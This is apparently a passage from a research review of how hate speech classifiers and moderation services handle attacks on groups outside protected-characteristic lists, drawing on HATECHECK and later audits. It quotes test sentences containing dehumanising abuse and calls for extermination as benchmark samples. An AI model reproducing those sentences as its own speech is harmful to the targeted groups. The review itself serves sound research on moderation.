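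The F1 score for hate was often over 0.70 when the training and test groups matched, but often fell below 0.40 when they didn't. Hate made up 30% of the posts in the resampled data, so a program that flagged every post would have a precision of 0.30, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.46. A model that scores below 0.40 is therefore missing a lot of the hate. For example, a model with a precision of 0.70 and an F1 of 0.40 finds only 28% of the hateful posts.

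The loss depended more on a group's demographic category than on whether the group was socially dominant or marginalised. Models trained on groups from the same category, such as two religions or two ethnic groups, behaved alike. In a second experiment, Yoder and colleagues combined the groups into three categories (race, religion, and gender and sexuality), and F1 still fell by almost half in some cases. Transfer from race or religion to gender and sexuality was especially poor. Occupation and politics are also separate categories, which is a reason to expect a large loss there too.

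There is also reason to expect a smaller drop in detection when people attack a new group with familiar insults. Yoder and colleagues found that much of the vocabulary of hate is specific to its target, because it draws on particular stereotypes and histories. A model trained on racist posts may never have seen the insults that people use against women. "Artists are parasites" uses an insult also found in attacks on listed groups, so a model might recognise it more easily than an unfamiliar sexist slur. These experiments test new groups and new words together, so they can't show how well a model detects a familiar dehumanising comparison applied to a new group.

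Bourgeade, Chiril and colleagues (2023), in *What Did You Learn To Hate?*, found an even wider gap with five larger models. They trained the models on posts about race and immigration, then tested them on Evalita, a collection of tweets labelled for misogyny. The models' macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for hateful and normal posts) was between 0.36 and 0.42. Labelling every tweet normal would score about 0.36 on a collection with Evalita's share of misogyny, so some of these models flagged almost nothing. The same models scored between 0.83 and 0.89 when trained on posts about gender.

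Differences in how the data was collected and labelled explain part of that gap. The gender training data included other tweets from Evalita, while the racism data came from other collections with different labelling rules. Models trained on two general hate speech datasets, which don't focus on one kind of target, scored between 0.54 and 0.64. General data helped, but these models still scored far below those trained on posts about gender.

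### Why one study found a much smaller gap

In *Improving Generalization of Hate Speech Detection Systems to Novel Target Groups*, Ludwig, Dolos and colleagues (2022) avoided differences in labelling by using a single dataset, HateXplain, whose annotators recorded a target for harmless posts as well as hateful ones. They trained a small neural network on posts about one kind of target, either race, religion or sexual orientation. Its average macro F1 was 0.483 on the kind it was trained on and 0.450 on the other two, a relative drop of only 7%.

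The separate results behind the two averages look quite different. These are the scores of the plain model, without any attempt at adaptation:

| Trained on | Tested on race | Tested on religion | Tested on sexual orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Religion | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.42 |

On posts about race, the score fell from 0.56 to 0.36 when the model was trained on posts about sexual orientation instead. But the model trained on race did better on religion than the model trained on religion, 0.52 against 0.47, and better on sexual orientation than the model trained on that. This is probably because the training sets differed in size, with 170 to 1,424 posts per label depending on the target. In the averages, the gains from a larger training set cancel much of the loss from testing on an unfamiliar target.

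The studies also use different measures. Yoder and colleagues report F1 for hate alone, while Ludwig and colleagues average it over three labels: normal, offensive and hateful. Their plain model reached only 0.287 on offensive posts. When a model does badly on one of three labels even for the groups it was trained on, its average score has less room to fall on other groups. The model was also much weaker than DistilBERT, which had been trained on a large amount of general text before it was trained on hate speech. The 7% figure is therefore poor evidence that targets hardly matter, and the studies agree more closely than their main figures suggest.

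Neither study provides much evidence about unlisted targets. All ten groups in Yoder and colleagues' study are defined by race, religion, gender or sexuality, because the researchers required at least 900 hateful posts per group and targets defined by politics, interests or age fell short. Ludwig and colleagues introduce their paper with the example of virologists, an occupational group that became a target of hate during the COVID-19 pandemic. But they had to drop HateXplain's "Other" targets from their experiments, along with gender and origin, because each had fewer than 60 posts labelled as hate speech. Researchers tend to lack labelled posts about the same groups that a policy leaves out.

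### Transfer to politics and sports

One large experiment goes beyond the usual lists, and its results are much more encouraging. In *Large-Scale Hate Speech Detection with Cross-Domain Transfer*, Toraman, Şahinuç and Yilmaz collected 100,000 tweets in English and 100,000 in Turkish in 2022 or shortly before. Each language had 20,000 tweets on each of five topics: religion, gender, race, politics and sports. They trained a language model on one topic, tested it on another, and divided its score by the score of a model trained on the second topic. This figure, which they call the recovery ratio, averaged 96% in English.

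Politics and sports, the two topics that aren't protected characteristics, were among the easiest to transfer to. Models trained on tweets about gender recovered 99% on both. Race was the worst of the three protected topics to train on, but models trained on it still recovered 96% on politics and 94% on sports.

The English figures are less impressive than they look because Toraman and colleagues used a weighted F1, in which each label counts in proportion to its frequency. Only 1,610 of the 20,000 English tweets about politics were hateful, so F1 for hate makes up 8% of the score. If a model's F1 for hate fell from 0.50 to 0.10 when it was applied to tweets about politics, and nothing else changed, the weighted score would drop by 0.08 × 0.40, or about 0.03, from the 0.81 of a model trained on politics. The recovery ratio would still be 96%, even though the model had lost most of its ability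 to detect hate.

The Turkish tweets are a better test. In that sample, 38% of the tweets about politics and 32% of those about sports were hateful, so the score would fall sharply if a model became much worse at detecting hate. Average recovery was 90% for politics and 94% for sports. Even if the whole loss on politics came from the hate label, the F1 for that label would have fallen by about 0.20 on average, which is a substantial loss but much smaller than the drops Yoder and colleagues found between protected groups.

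This is the best evidence among these experiments that training on protected groups helps with others, but it has two weaknesses. First, Toraman and colleagues sorted tweets by keywords such as "Biden", "minister" and "referee", which identify the topic but not the victim. A tweet about politics may attack a minister because she is a woman. Second, they labelled tweets as hate only if they targeted people, threatened them or incited violence because of some identifying trait, and they labelled humiliation and insults as offensive. A threat to kill sounds much the same whoever it is aimed at. Dehumanising comparisons without a threat could fall under either label, so the recovery ratios don't show how well models transfer on those.

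Models trained on sports lost an average of 11% of their score in English and 15% in Turkish when tested on other topics. Toraman and colleagues suggest that sports fans' slang may be the cause. A platform that collected abuse of referees to broaden its training data might therefore find that this helps less with other unlisted groups than it hoped.

### Adapting a model to a new group

Ludwig and colleagues also tried to close the gap with unlabelled posts, which are much cheaper than labelled ones. Their best method was curriculum labelling. In the first round, they used the trained model to predict labels for posts about the new group, added the fifth of those posts with the most confident predictions to the training data, and retrained the model from scratch. Each later round added another fifth.

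This raised the average score on the new group from 0.450 to 0.498, which the paper reports as a gain of 10.7%. That figure overstates the effect of adaptation, because the adapted models also trained on extra copies of the labelled posts, made by translating them into another language and back, and on batches with equal numbers of each label. A model trained with both of these improvements but no posts about the new group scored 0.475. Adaptation added 0.023 to that score, or just under 5%.

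More than half of that gain came without any posts about the group in the test. When Ludwig and colleagues adapted a model to one group and tested it on a third group it had never seen, it scored 0.488, up from 0.475.

Curriculum labelling can reinforce a model's existing mistakes. If a model scores attacks on artists as harmless with high confidence, it will add them to its training data with that label, and the next round will train it to repeat the mistake. Ludwig and colleagues selected high-confidence predictions separately for each label, which limits this problem but can't correct a wrong prediction.

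Adversarial training applies the idea of removing the group from the post to the model's internal representation. A second network learns to predict from that representation which collection a post came from, and training changes the representation until the second network can't. Ludwig and colleagues reached 0.496 this way. Markov and colleagues at OpenAI used a related method to reduce the effect of differences between public datasets and the company's own users' text. It raised the area under the curve for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.491 when only public data were available, but lowered it from 0.551 to 0.476 once the templates were in the training data.

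*Hate Speech Detection with Generalizable Target-aware Fairness* (Chen, Risius and colleagues, 2024) presents GetFair, a system designed to handle groups that appear after training. One of its networks takes the standard word embedding of a group's name, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and produces a filter for that group. The filter removes traces of the group from a post before the classifier scores it. Because similar names produce similar filters, GetFair can make a filter for a group it has never seen, whether that group is "artists" or "Muslims".

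In each of four tests, Chen and colleagues held out a different pair of targets from training: Muslims and white people; women and Black people; religion and sexuality; and age and disability. GetFair's F1 on the held-out targets ranged from 0.66 to 0.77. With women and Black people held out, it scored 0.77, compared with 0.62 for the best of five rival methods. With age and disability held out, it led by only 0.73 to 0.71. Of these targets, age is the closest to an unlisted one, because Meta and TikTok protect it only under certain conditions.

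GetFair was compared only with other methods for reducing bias, so the comparison doesn't show how much performance an ordinary classifier would have lost on the same groups. Chen and colleagues also measured fairness by how far each group's error rates were from the overall rates, and a model can score well on that measure by missing the same share of abuse against every group. In the test on religion and sexuality, the method with the best fairness score was 50% accurate. GetFair also needs a label for the group each post is about, which human annotators had provided in these datasets. On a platform, another program would have to identify artists as the target before the filter could work.

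### Abuse of poor people

Speech about poor people is a direct test, because the platforms' lists leave out poverty and most research on biased language covers racism and sexism. In *Tackling Social Bias against the Poor*, Curto, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2025) built what they describe as the first dataset on aporophobia, the philosopher Adela Cortina's 1990s term for rejection of and contempt for the poor. Kiritchenko and others had concluded in 2023 that existing models and datasets were not effective for detecting it.

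Curto and colleagues collected tweets containing neutral terms such as "homeless" and "welfare recipients", because a random sample would have contained very little aporophobia and a search for insults would have found only those the researchers already knew. They used software to sort 600,000 of the tweets into 142 topics and chose 15 topics to sample from, including crime, drug abuse and smell. Of the 1,816 tweets that annotators labelled, 520 expressed the writer's own contempt for the poor, 723 reported or criticised other people's, and 573 did neither.

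The researchers then tried two popular toxicity models, both trained to detect abusive language in general. Because the models give yes-or-no output, the researchers counted only direct contempt as toxic. The models' weighted F1 scores were 0.60 and 0.64, while RoBERTa, a language model of similar design, scored 0.80 after training on the tweets about poverty. The toxicity models were 63% and 67% accurate. Flagging nothing would have been more accurate, since about 71% of the tweets were not direct contempt.

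Not all of this can be attributed to the unfamiliar target, because many of the tweets that count as direct contempt contain no abusive language. One calls for homeless encampments to be cleaned up, and another says that alcohol is the drink of the poor and frustrated. Curto and colleagues note that most aporophobic posts don't break platform rules. A toxicity model might also let similar remarks about a listed group pass, but the experiment has no such group for comparison.

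The test may even count some correct flags as errors because of how posts were labelled. The annotation guide treats discrimination, physical attack and extermination as things that a post can only report. The paper's own example of extermination is "Poor people should be euthanized". An annotator who followed the guide literally would label that post as reporting, which the test counts as non-toxic. The result therefore shows that general toxicity models are bad at finding contempt for poor people. It does not show how many posts calling poor people vermin the models would miss, because measuring that requires posts chosen for the purpose.

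Training on the missing group helped, but it also brought back the original shortcut. In the harder task of separating direct contempt, reports and neutral tweets, the best trained model had an F1 of 0.64 and mislabelled more than half of the neutral tweets as contempt or reports. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, scored 0.63 when its prompt included nine examples. The task was also hard for people, as annotators agreed on only 71% of the tweets before discussing them.

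Some of the trained model's errors came from the topic of the tweets. In the topic on immigrants and refugees, 57% of the tweets expressed direct contempt, and the model had trouble distinguishing those from harmless ones. For example, it marked a tweet as contempt for saying it was sad that there were so many refugees and homeless people in the world. A platform that adds a new group to its training data therefore also needs plenty of harmless posts about that group, or the group's name will itself raise a post's score.

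## Tests of moderation services on listed and unlisted groups

Many websites send each post to a moderation service run by a company such as OpenAI or Google instead of training their own classifier. The service returns scores. Outsiders can't inspect the companies' training data, but they can submit the same insult about different groups and compare the scores. The results depend a good deal on which of a service's scores the researchers count.

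### Abuse of artists and capitalists in HATECHECK

One of the 29 tests in *HATECHECK* consists of 62 sentences that abuse groups outside its list, including "Artists are parasites to our society" and "Death to all capitalists". *HATECHECK* labels all 62 as non-hateful, so 100% minus a model's accuracy on this test is the share of the sentences it flagged. This share roughly measures whether the model reacts to abuse of unlisted groups.

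Röttger and colleagues tested four models. Two were versions of BERT, an early language model from Google, each trained on a different collection of tweets (A and B in the table). The others were the commercial services Perspective, from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, and SiftNinja, from Two Hat. The table gives the percentage of sentences that each model flagged as hateful in four of the tests.

| Sentences | BERT A | BERT B | Perspective | SiftNinja |
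|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit dehumanisation of protected groups | 91.4 | 80.7 | 98.6 | 10.0 |
| Abuse of unlisted groups | 64.5 | 40.3 | 37.1 | 1.6 |
| Abuse of objects | 12.3 | 15.4 | 4.6 | 0.0 |
| Neutral statements about protected groups | 79.4 | 41.3 | 15.9 | 0.0 |

All four models flagged abuse of unlisted groups much less often than dehumanisation of protected ones. The results for neutral sentences, in the bottom row, make this comparison unreliable for the BERT models. BERT A flagged 79% of neutral sentences such as "I live with two Muslims", a higher rate than for abuse of artists and capitalists. The group names may therefore account for much of its 91% rate on dehumanising sentences.

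Perspective flagged 37% of the abuse of unlisted groups, but few neutral sentences and hardly any abuse of objects ("I really can't stand cauliflower"). So its ability to detect abuse of people extended to unlisted groups, though it was much weaker there than for protected groups.

SiftNinja got the highest score on the test, 98.4%, because it flagged almost nothing. It caught only 9% of the hateful sentences in *HATECHECK*. A high score for not flagging abuse of artists therefore doesn't show that a model understands the definition.

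The top two rows are also less comparable than they look. The 62 sentences mix dehumanisation with threats, and the small sample gives the 37% rate a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Perspective's score was for "identity attack", meaning hateful comments about someone because of their identity, and it's debatable whether being an artist is an identity in that sense. The misses could therefore have occurred because the definition excludes artists, or because what the model learned about other groups didn't transfer to them. The models are also old, since the researchers tested Perspective in December 2020 and SiftNinja in January 2021. The current language models that Wang and Song tested flag more abuse than the *HATECHECK* definition covers.

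Röttger and colleagues suggest that developers whose model fails a test write extra training examples like the ones it misclassified. For this test, developers would add more examples of abuse against artists, labelled as non-hateful, which would reinforce the exclusion of such abuse from what the model detects as hate speech.

### The same sentences about Trump voters, furries and homeless people

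Most *HATECHECK* sentences come from templates with a gap for the group's name, so new groups are easy to add. In *Classification is a RAG problem*, Willats, Pennington and colleagues (2025) added Trump voters, homeless people and furries, who are fans of animal characters with human traits. Each group had 460 sentences, 354 of them hateful if we ignore whether the group is protected. In April and May 2025 they ran the original test and the new sentences through OpenAI's moderation service, Llama Guard 3 and Perspective. They scored each service on its hate category alone and then on all its categories together. Comparing the two scores comes close to separating cases where the service's definition of hate excludes the group from cases where the classifier fails to transfer what it learned to a new group.

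Willats and colleagues report F1 and accuracy for the new groups, and recall follows from those two figures. Accuracy gives the total number of errors, E. If TP is the number of hateful sentences caught, then F1 = 2TP / (2TP + E), and therefore

TP = F1 × E / (2 × (1 − F1))

For example, Llama Guard's hate category was 31.7% accurate on the 460 sentences about Trump voters, so it made 314 errors. Its F1 of 0.211 means it caught 0.211 × 314 / (2 × 0.789) = 42 of the 354 attacks, a recall of 12%. The table gives recall in per cent for all three services, and its first column of figures covers the seven protected groups of the original test.

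| Service and categories counted | Listed groups | Trump voters | Furries | Homeless people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, hate only | 100 | 81 | 78 | 99 |
| OpenAI, any category | 100 | 98 or more | 98 or more | 98 or more |
| Llama Guard 3, hate only | 81 | 12 | 20 | 48 |
| Llama Guard 3, any category | 90 | 31 | 33 | 65 |
| Perspective, identity attack only | 81 | 5 | 12 | 7 |
| Perspective, any category | 91 | 71 | 63 | 66 |

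Most of the drop in Perspective's detection rate occurs because its definition of an identity attack excludes unlisted groups. Its identity attack score caught only 5% of the attacks on Trump voters, but with its other scores included, it caught 71%. A website that checked only the identity attack score would have concluded that Perspective missed nearly all of this abuse, when its other scores flagged most of it.

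Even when all its categories were counted, Perspective caught fewer attacks on unlisted groups than on listed ones. Part of this gap arises because attacks on listed groups can be flagged by one additional score. The rest looks like a failure to transfer to unlisted groups, since the definition of general toxicity doesn't list any groups.

The OpenAI result is odder. Its hate definition lists neither homelessness nor politics, yet its hate score flagged nearly all the attacks on homeless people and four-fifths of those on Trump voters. A platform that acts only on this score would therefore miss fewer of these attacks than the written definition implies. But the same score flagged only 23 of the 1,165 non-hateful sentences in the original test, so it flagged at most 23 of the 62 that abuse groups such as artists, a much smaller share than for Trump voters.

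One possible explanation is that the model was trained on sentences from the test, since OpenAI used some of them to train an earlier moderation model. If the current model's training data also included them, it may have learned to classify these particular sentences about artists as harmless and the same templates as hateful with almost any other group filled in. That would also raise OpenAI's scores on the new groups, because their sentences use the same templates. The scores would probably be lower on previously unpublished sentences, though it's hard to guess by how much.

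Llama Guard's misses can't be sorted this way, because "safe" is often the correct output for such abuse under its standard categories. It flagged 48% of attacks on homeless people as hate, compared with 12% of attacks on Trump voters. Perhaps the model applies "sensitive, personal characteristics" broadly enough to include being homeless but not voting for a particular candidate.

Counting all of OpenAI's moderation categories catches more dehumanising sentences than the hate score alone, but it also flags more harmless ones. The hate score flagged about two of the 318 harmless sentences about the three new groups, while all categories together flagged up to 70. Many of the harmless sentences deny or condemn an insult, as in "You have to stop calling [them] disgusting", which makes them hard to classify correctly for any model that reacts to the insult itself.

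Willats and colleagues work for Contextual AI, which sells a competing system. That system had the highest F1 on the new groups, 0.972, compared with 0.968 for OpenAI's combined categories. The researchers had added the three groups to their own system's written policy, but they could not do the same for the other services. Neither their employment nor the policy change affects the comparison between categories within one service, which is the more useful part of the experiment.

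### Average scores for 125 groups

In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) tested 125 groups using a factorial design, which combines every value of each factor with every value of the others. Each sentence began with "all" or "some", named a group, and made one of 55 hostile statements about it, such as "are animals" or "are ruining our country". Most sentences also had one of 70 endings: 25 were mild incitement, 25 were strong incitement ("and they need to be exterminated") and 20 were specific calls to action, such as burning down a building. This produced 958,500 hateful sentences, or 7,668 per group, a total that fits 54 hostile statements better than 55. About 378,750 more sentences were positive or neutral.

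They ran the sentences through seven systems: the moderation services of OpenAI and the French company Mistral, four general language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3), and Perspective. They converted each system's output to a score from 0 to 1. The language models got a short prompt that asked for a hate speech rating from 1 to 10 and a yes-or-no decision, without defining hate speech. When they tried ten different prompts, some with definitions, each model's answers barely changed.

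Averaged over the seven systems, the scores for the hateful sentences were as follows.

| Category | Groups | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual orientation | 8 | 0.822 |
| Race | 20 | 0.786 |
| Gender | 9 | 0.769 |
| Religion | 13 | 0.737 |
| Disabilities | 13 | 0.719 |
| Occupation | 3 | 0.696 |
| Migration | 6 | 0.686 |
| Age | 5 | 0.599 |
| Class | 10 | 0.576 |
| Education | 9 | 0.557 |
| Ideology | 17 | 0.557 |
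| Interest groups | 12 | 0.500 |

Fasching and Lelkes conclude that the systems recognise hate against traditionally protected classes more readily than hate against other groups. The order of the categories in the table supports this conclusion, but the categories also differ in ways other than legal protection.

Slurs account for some of the gap. Going by the labels in the study's appendix, five of the eight entries under sexual orientation appear to be slurs, as do six of the nine under gender and most of those under race. A slur raises the score by itself. Even positive sentences such as "All [slur] are great people" scored 0.616 on average with the most severe anti-Black slur.

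Religion is a fairer comparison, because only one of its 13 entries is a slur and the others include Lutherans and agnostics. It still scored 0.737, against 0.576 for class, which has insulting entries of its own, such as "hobos". So slurs raise the highest scores in the table but can't explain all of the difference between listed and unlisted groups.

The full list of political groups includes Nazis, fascists, white nationalists and members of the Ku Klux Klan, and a system is arguably right to give "All Nazis are evil" a low hate score. If four of the 17 ideology groups were extremists and averaged 0.30, the other 13 would average 0.64, which is much closer to the average for religion but still below it. Extremist groups can't explain the low scores for class or education, whose entries are people like the poor, the rich and college students.

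Some of the statements also suit certain targets better than others. "Need to go back to where they came from" and "are diluting our heritage" are familiar attacks on migrants and ethnic minorities, but they sound strange when applied to graduate students, and a model may give them a low score for that reason. This would lower the averages for education and interest groups even if the models gave insults that make sense for anyone the same score for every group.

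The study has a further weakness as a test of dehumanising speech. Its design pairs every statement with 70 inciting endings and one blank ending, so the averages mostly describe hostile statements followed by a call to do something about the group. Only some of those statements are dehumanising. Scores for the sentences with the blank ending would be more useful here. The two researchers have since started to examine the effect of calls to action and to compare the scores with people's judgements, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*.

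Occupation scored surprisingly high, but three groups are too few to conclude much. The list of 125 does not include artists, journalists, police officers or teachers. Most of its entries about work are either broad categories, such as blue-collar workers, or terms for sex workers.

### Woke people, Christians and the missing harassment score

In the study's best-known example, the average score for identical hateful sentences about "woke people" ranged from 0.417 on OpenAI's service to 0.943 on Mistral's. Fasching and Lelkes take this as evidence that what a platform filters depends largely on which system it chooses.

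But scores from different companies aren't necessarily comparable. Mistral's service averaged 0.943 over all the hateful sentences, exactly its average for those about woke people. Fasching and Lelkes worked out from the pattern of decisions that Mistral's service flags a sentence when its score exceeds about 0.629, and OpenAI's when it exceeds about 0.40. OpenAI's average for woke people is just above its estimated threshold, but the scores varied so widely that the average doesn't show how many of the sentences it flagged.

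The general language models did not flag sentences at a fixed score. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged nearly everything that contained certain slurs, however low the score. Mistral Large flagged sentences about Christians and woke people from a score of about 0.4, but flagged those with anti-Black slurs only above 0.6. A low average score for a group can therefore exaggerate how much abuse of that group a model fails to flag.

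Comparing two groups within one system avoids most of this problem. For six of the systems, the study gives figures for both Christians, a listed group, and woke people, an unlisted one. The test sentences are the same apart from the group's name, and neither name is a slur as the study uses the word.

| System | Christians | Woke people | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 0.814 | 0.417 | 0.397 |
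| GPT-4o | 0.588 | 0.464 | 0.124 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.642 | 0.538 | 0.104 |
| Perspective | 0.588 | 0.508 | 0.080 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.711 | 0.646 | 0.065 |
| Mistral moderation | 0.970 | 0.943 | 0.027 |

All six services gave higher scores to speech about the listed group, but only OpenAI's did so by a wide margin. One would expect this gap if the researchers counted OpenAI's hate score but not its harassment score, because OpenAI classifies abuse of unlisted groups as harassment.

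The paper isn't entirely clear about whether it left out OpenAI's harassment score. A footnote on terminology lists "hate and harassment scores" among the company terms that the researchers standardised, but the limitations section describes harassment as a separate dimension that needs its own evaluation. The limitations section is more specific, and the figures fit it. In the test by Willats and colleagues, OpenAI's service caught almost every attack on Trump voters once all categories counted, so including a harassment score would probably have lifted the figure for woke people well above 0.417. If the score was left out, the largest gap in the table results mostly from a definition of hate that excludes such groups.

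Perspective's gap is smaller but harder to justify, because Fasching and Lelkes used its toxicity score, which is supposed to measure rude or disrespectful language about anyone. The sentences differed only in the group named, so the 0.08 difference must come from the names. Either "Christians" raises the score or the model detects the abuse less well when it is about woke people, but one pair of groups isn't enough to tell which.

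Mistral's service has the smallest gap between listed and unlisted groups, but it also gives some harmless sentences high scores because of the group they name. It scored positive statements about white nationalists and Klan members above 0.99, while OpenAI's service scored them 0.02 and 0.03. Positive sentences without slurs averaged around 0.1 on Mistral and Perspective and below 0.02 on most of the other systems. A system that gives nearly every hostile sentence a high score can more easily treat groups alike, but it also wrongly flags more posts.

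### How much listed groups differ from each other

A gap in scores between listed and unlisted groups is hard to interpret without knowing how much a service's scores vary among the listed groups. Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024), in *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*, measured this variation with 333 *HATECHECK* templates, each filled with the same seven protected groups. All the models they tested gave higher scores to sentences naming gay people, Black people or Muslims than to those naming women or disabled people.

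On a second set of more natural sentences, written by a language model, Perspective's identity attack score detected 97% of hate against Black people and 95% against Muslims, but only 62% against women, 58% against immigrants and 55% against disabled people. The larger version of Llama Guard 3 was more even, with its lowest recall at 79% for immigrants. Recall can therefore differ by about 40 percentage points even among groups that every system is supposed to protect. Llama Guard's fall from 81% to 12% for Trump voters is much larger than that, but Perspective's fall from 91% to 71%, with all categories counted, is within that range.

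Detection depends on how hate is worded as much as on which group it targets. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to Perspective and to the moderation services of OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They used four collections of posts, each half hate and half harmless speech, and compared results for eight groups, all of which are on almost every list of protected groups. On short, explicit posts, OpenAI's service missed 9% of the hate and wrongly flagged 41% of the harmless posts. On posts that express a stereotype without open abuse, it missed 53% and wrongly flagged 9%. Perspective missed 75% of the hate in a collection of mostly machine-written sentences designed to be subtle.

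Those tests ran between March and August 2024, before OpenAI released its current moderation model. They suggest that tests built from template sentences can overstate how much hate a service detects. A service that catches an explicit insult such as "Artists are parasites" may still miss a post that treats artists as vermin without using the word. If services miss half of the subtle hate against groups they were built to protect, there is little reason to expect them to do better for artists.

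The same audit found that group names alone affect the scores of commercial services too. Replacing the name of a dominant group with that of a minority in non-hateful sentences usually raised the score, most of all for LGBTQ people. Hartmann and colleagues also found that annotators of the HateXplain collection, one of their sources, had labelled 85% of the sentences containing the experiment's neutral minority names as hate. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 sentences about Jewish people in one collection, although only 200 were hateful.

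### The speech that services flag by mistake

In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025) measured only how often services wrongly flag acceptable speech. They divided a service's false-positive rate for text about one group by its rate for all text, so 1 means the service wrongly flags text about that group as often as text overall, and 2 means twice as often. The text ranged from online comments to plot summaries of films and television episodes. The nine groups included men, white people and Christians as well as minorities.

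On the comments, OpenAI's yes-or-no flag wrongly flagged acceptable text about religions other than Christianity at 2.19 times its overall false-positive rate. That overall rate was about 20%, so it wrongly flagged roughly 44% of acceptable comments about those religions. Llama Guard's highest ratio on the comments, 2.33, was for text about white people, a dominant group.

The researchers then read 50 of each service's mistakes on the comments. Politics came up in 42 of OpenAI's mistakes, 35 of those by Anthropic's Claude, 26 of Llama Guard's and 6 of Perspective's. Much of this material was argumentative, and the researchers counted any mention of a political figure, system or ideology as political, so these figures don't show how many of the comments abused a political group. Some may have been abuse that a wider policy would cover but the datasets label as acceptable.

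Either way, these mistakes matter for any plan to protect political groups. A platform that set its service to flag attacks on parties and their voters more readily would be doing so in the area where several services already make most of their errors. There is no comparable evidence for occupations, since none of the nine groups is defined by work.

Real posts show the same overlap between hate and other abuse. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) examined the tweets that detection models scored as most hateful in several languages. On average, 38% of the top 0.5% were offensive posts that did not target a protected group, and the study found these to be the main source of false positives. They include swearing aimed at nobody in particular, so the figure doesn't measure recall for unlisted groups, but it does mean that models give high hate scores on live data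 to a lot of abuse outside their definition of hate. A moderator who reviews the highest-scoring posts will see some attacks on unlisted groups, such as artists and capitalists, and will have to dismiss them.

### Audits from 2026

Newer audits still mostly cover listed groups. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors on text about 34 groups defined by race, religion, origin, gender, sexuality or disability. OpenAI's current moderation model had an F1 of 0.838 on machine-written text and 0.520 on posts by people. In text about gay people, Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts but wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, including a sentence by someone glad to be gay. Becker and colleagues had set each detector's threshold to maximise its overall F1, and the problem disappeared when they reran the test on the original study's results.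 A threshold that is best on average can work very badly for one group, so a platform that adds an unlisted group to its policy should check the threshold for that group separately.

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight systems built on language models, along with Perspective, on 300 posts containing slurs that the insulted community has reclaimed. Members of those communities had judged whether each use was friendly or derogatory. The systems' agreement with these judgements was close to chance. Answering "reclaimed" every time would have been right for about 59% of the posts, and only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model did better, both with extra definitions in the prompt. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

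Their audit appeared in November 2026, but GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 all date from 2024. OpenAI still offers the moderation model it released that year, so findings about that service remain current, unlike those about GPT-4o. The test by Willats and colleagues is still the most direct test of how a service that developers can use today handles speech about unlisted groups.

Jigsaw will shut Perspective down after 31 December 2026 and is offering no help with moving to a replacement (*Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*). Perspective's scores have already changed over the years. At the same threshold on the same *HATECHECK* sentences, its identity attack score caught 89.5% of the hate in 2020 and 81% in 2025, but it wrongly flagged far fewer harmless sentences in 2025. Researchers have only until the end of the month to check whether it would still flag 37% of the abuse of artists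 and capitalists.

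## Giving a language model a written definition, with and without a list

A platform that moderates with a policy prompt can protect artists by adding one word to its list of protected groups, or protect everyone by deleting the list. Neither change requires new labels or retraining. This would solve the problem of unlisted targets if models reliably applied the rule as written, but in tests since 2025 they have done so only partly.

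### Two policies and three posts

*Alignment Inertia*, a study from eBay by Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), used typical policy prompts. Each one tells the model that it is a content moderator, states the platform's rule and asks for a one-word answer, REMOVE or ALLOW.

Two short policies illustrate what changes when a platform deletes the list:

- Closed-list policy: "Remove a post if it attacks or dehumanises people because of their race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex, gender identity, sexual orientation or disability. Allow all other posts."
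- Membership policy: "Remove a post if it attacks or dehumanises people as members of a group, whatever the group. Allow criticism of what a group does or believes. Allow insults to one person that are not about a group."

| Post | Closed-list policy | Membership policy |
|---|---|---|
| Immigrants are parasites | Unclear | Remove |
| Artists are parasites | Allow | Remove |
| Landlords are bleeding tenants dry | Allow | Unclear |

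Under the closed-list policy, the model should flag a post only if it attacks people because of a characteristic on the list. "Artists are parasites" attacks people, but being an artist is not on the list, so the policy clearly allows the post. The sentence about immigrants is harder to classify because the list includes national origin but not immigration status.

Under the membership policy, both parasite sentences attack people as members of a group, so the model should remove both. The sentence about landlords mostly criticises what they do, which the policy allows. But bleeding something dry also evokes leeches, so moderators might well disagree about that sentence. With the closed list, they don't have to settle the disagreement, because landlords are unlisted. Without the list, every angry post about landlords, bankers or politicians needs a judgement about whether it criticises or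 dehumanises them.

### Naming one group and leaving out another

Wang and Song tested what happens when a definition names one group but not another. They took 421 *HATECHECK* templates, 325 hateful and 96 harmless, and filled each with seven groups in turn: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Four models classified the resulting 2,947 sentences and gave a short reason for each decision. The first prompt didn't define hate speech.

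To isolate the effect of the group's name, they calculated an excess error for each group g:

Δ_g = (1/|T|) × Σ_t [ e_tg − (1/6) × Σ_{h≠g} e_th ]

T is the set of templates and |T| is their number. e_tg is 1 if the model misclassifies template t when the template names group g, and 0 if the model is right. The second sum covers the other six groups. If a model misses a hateful template about women but catches it for the other six groups, that template contributes 1 to the total for women. If the model also misses it for immigrants, the contribution falls to 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. A template that the model misses for all seven groups contributes 0, because the wording explains the miss, not the group.

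Without a definition, the excess miss rate for women was 8.3 percentage points for Hy4 Preview, 4.4 for DeepSeek Flash, 1.6 for GLM-5.3-Flash and 0.6 for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Hy4 also had an excess of 2.9 points for immigrants.

Wang and Song then added *HATECHECK*'s definition of hate speech to the prompt. The definition's list of protected characteristics includes sex and "national or ethnic origin" but not immigration status, although *HATECHECK* labels attacks on immigrants as hateful.

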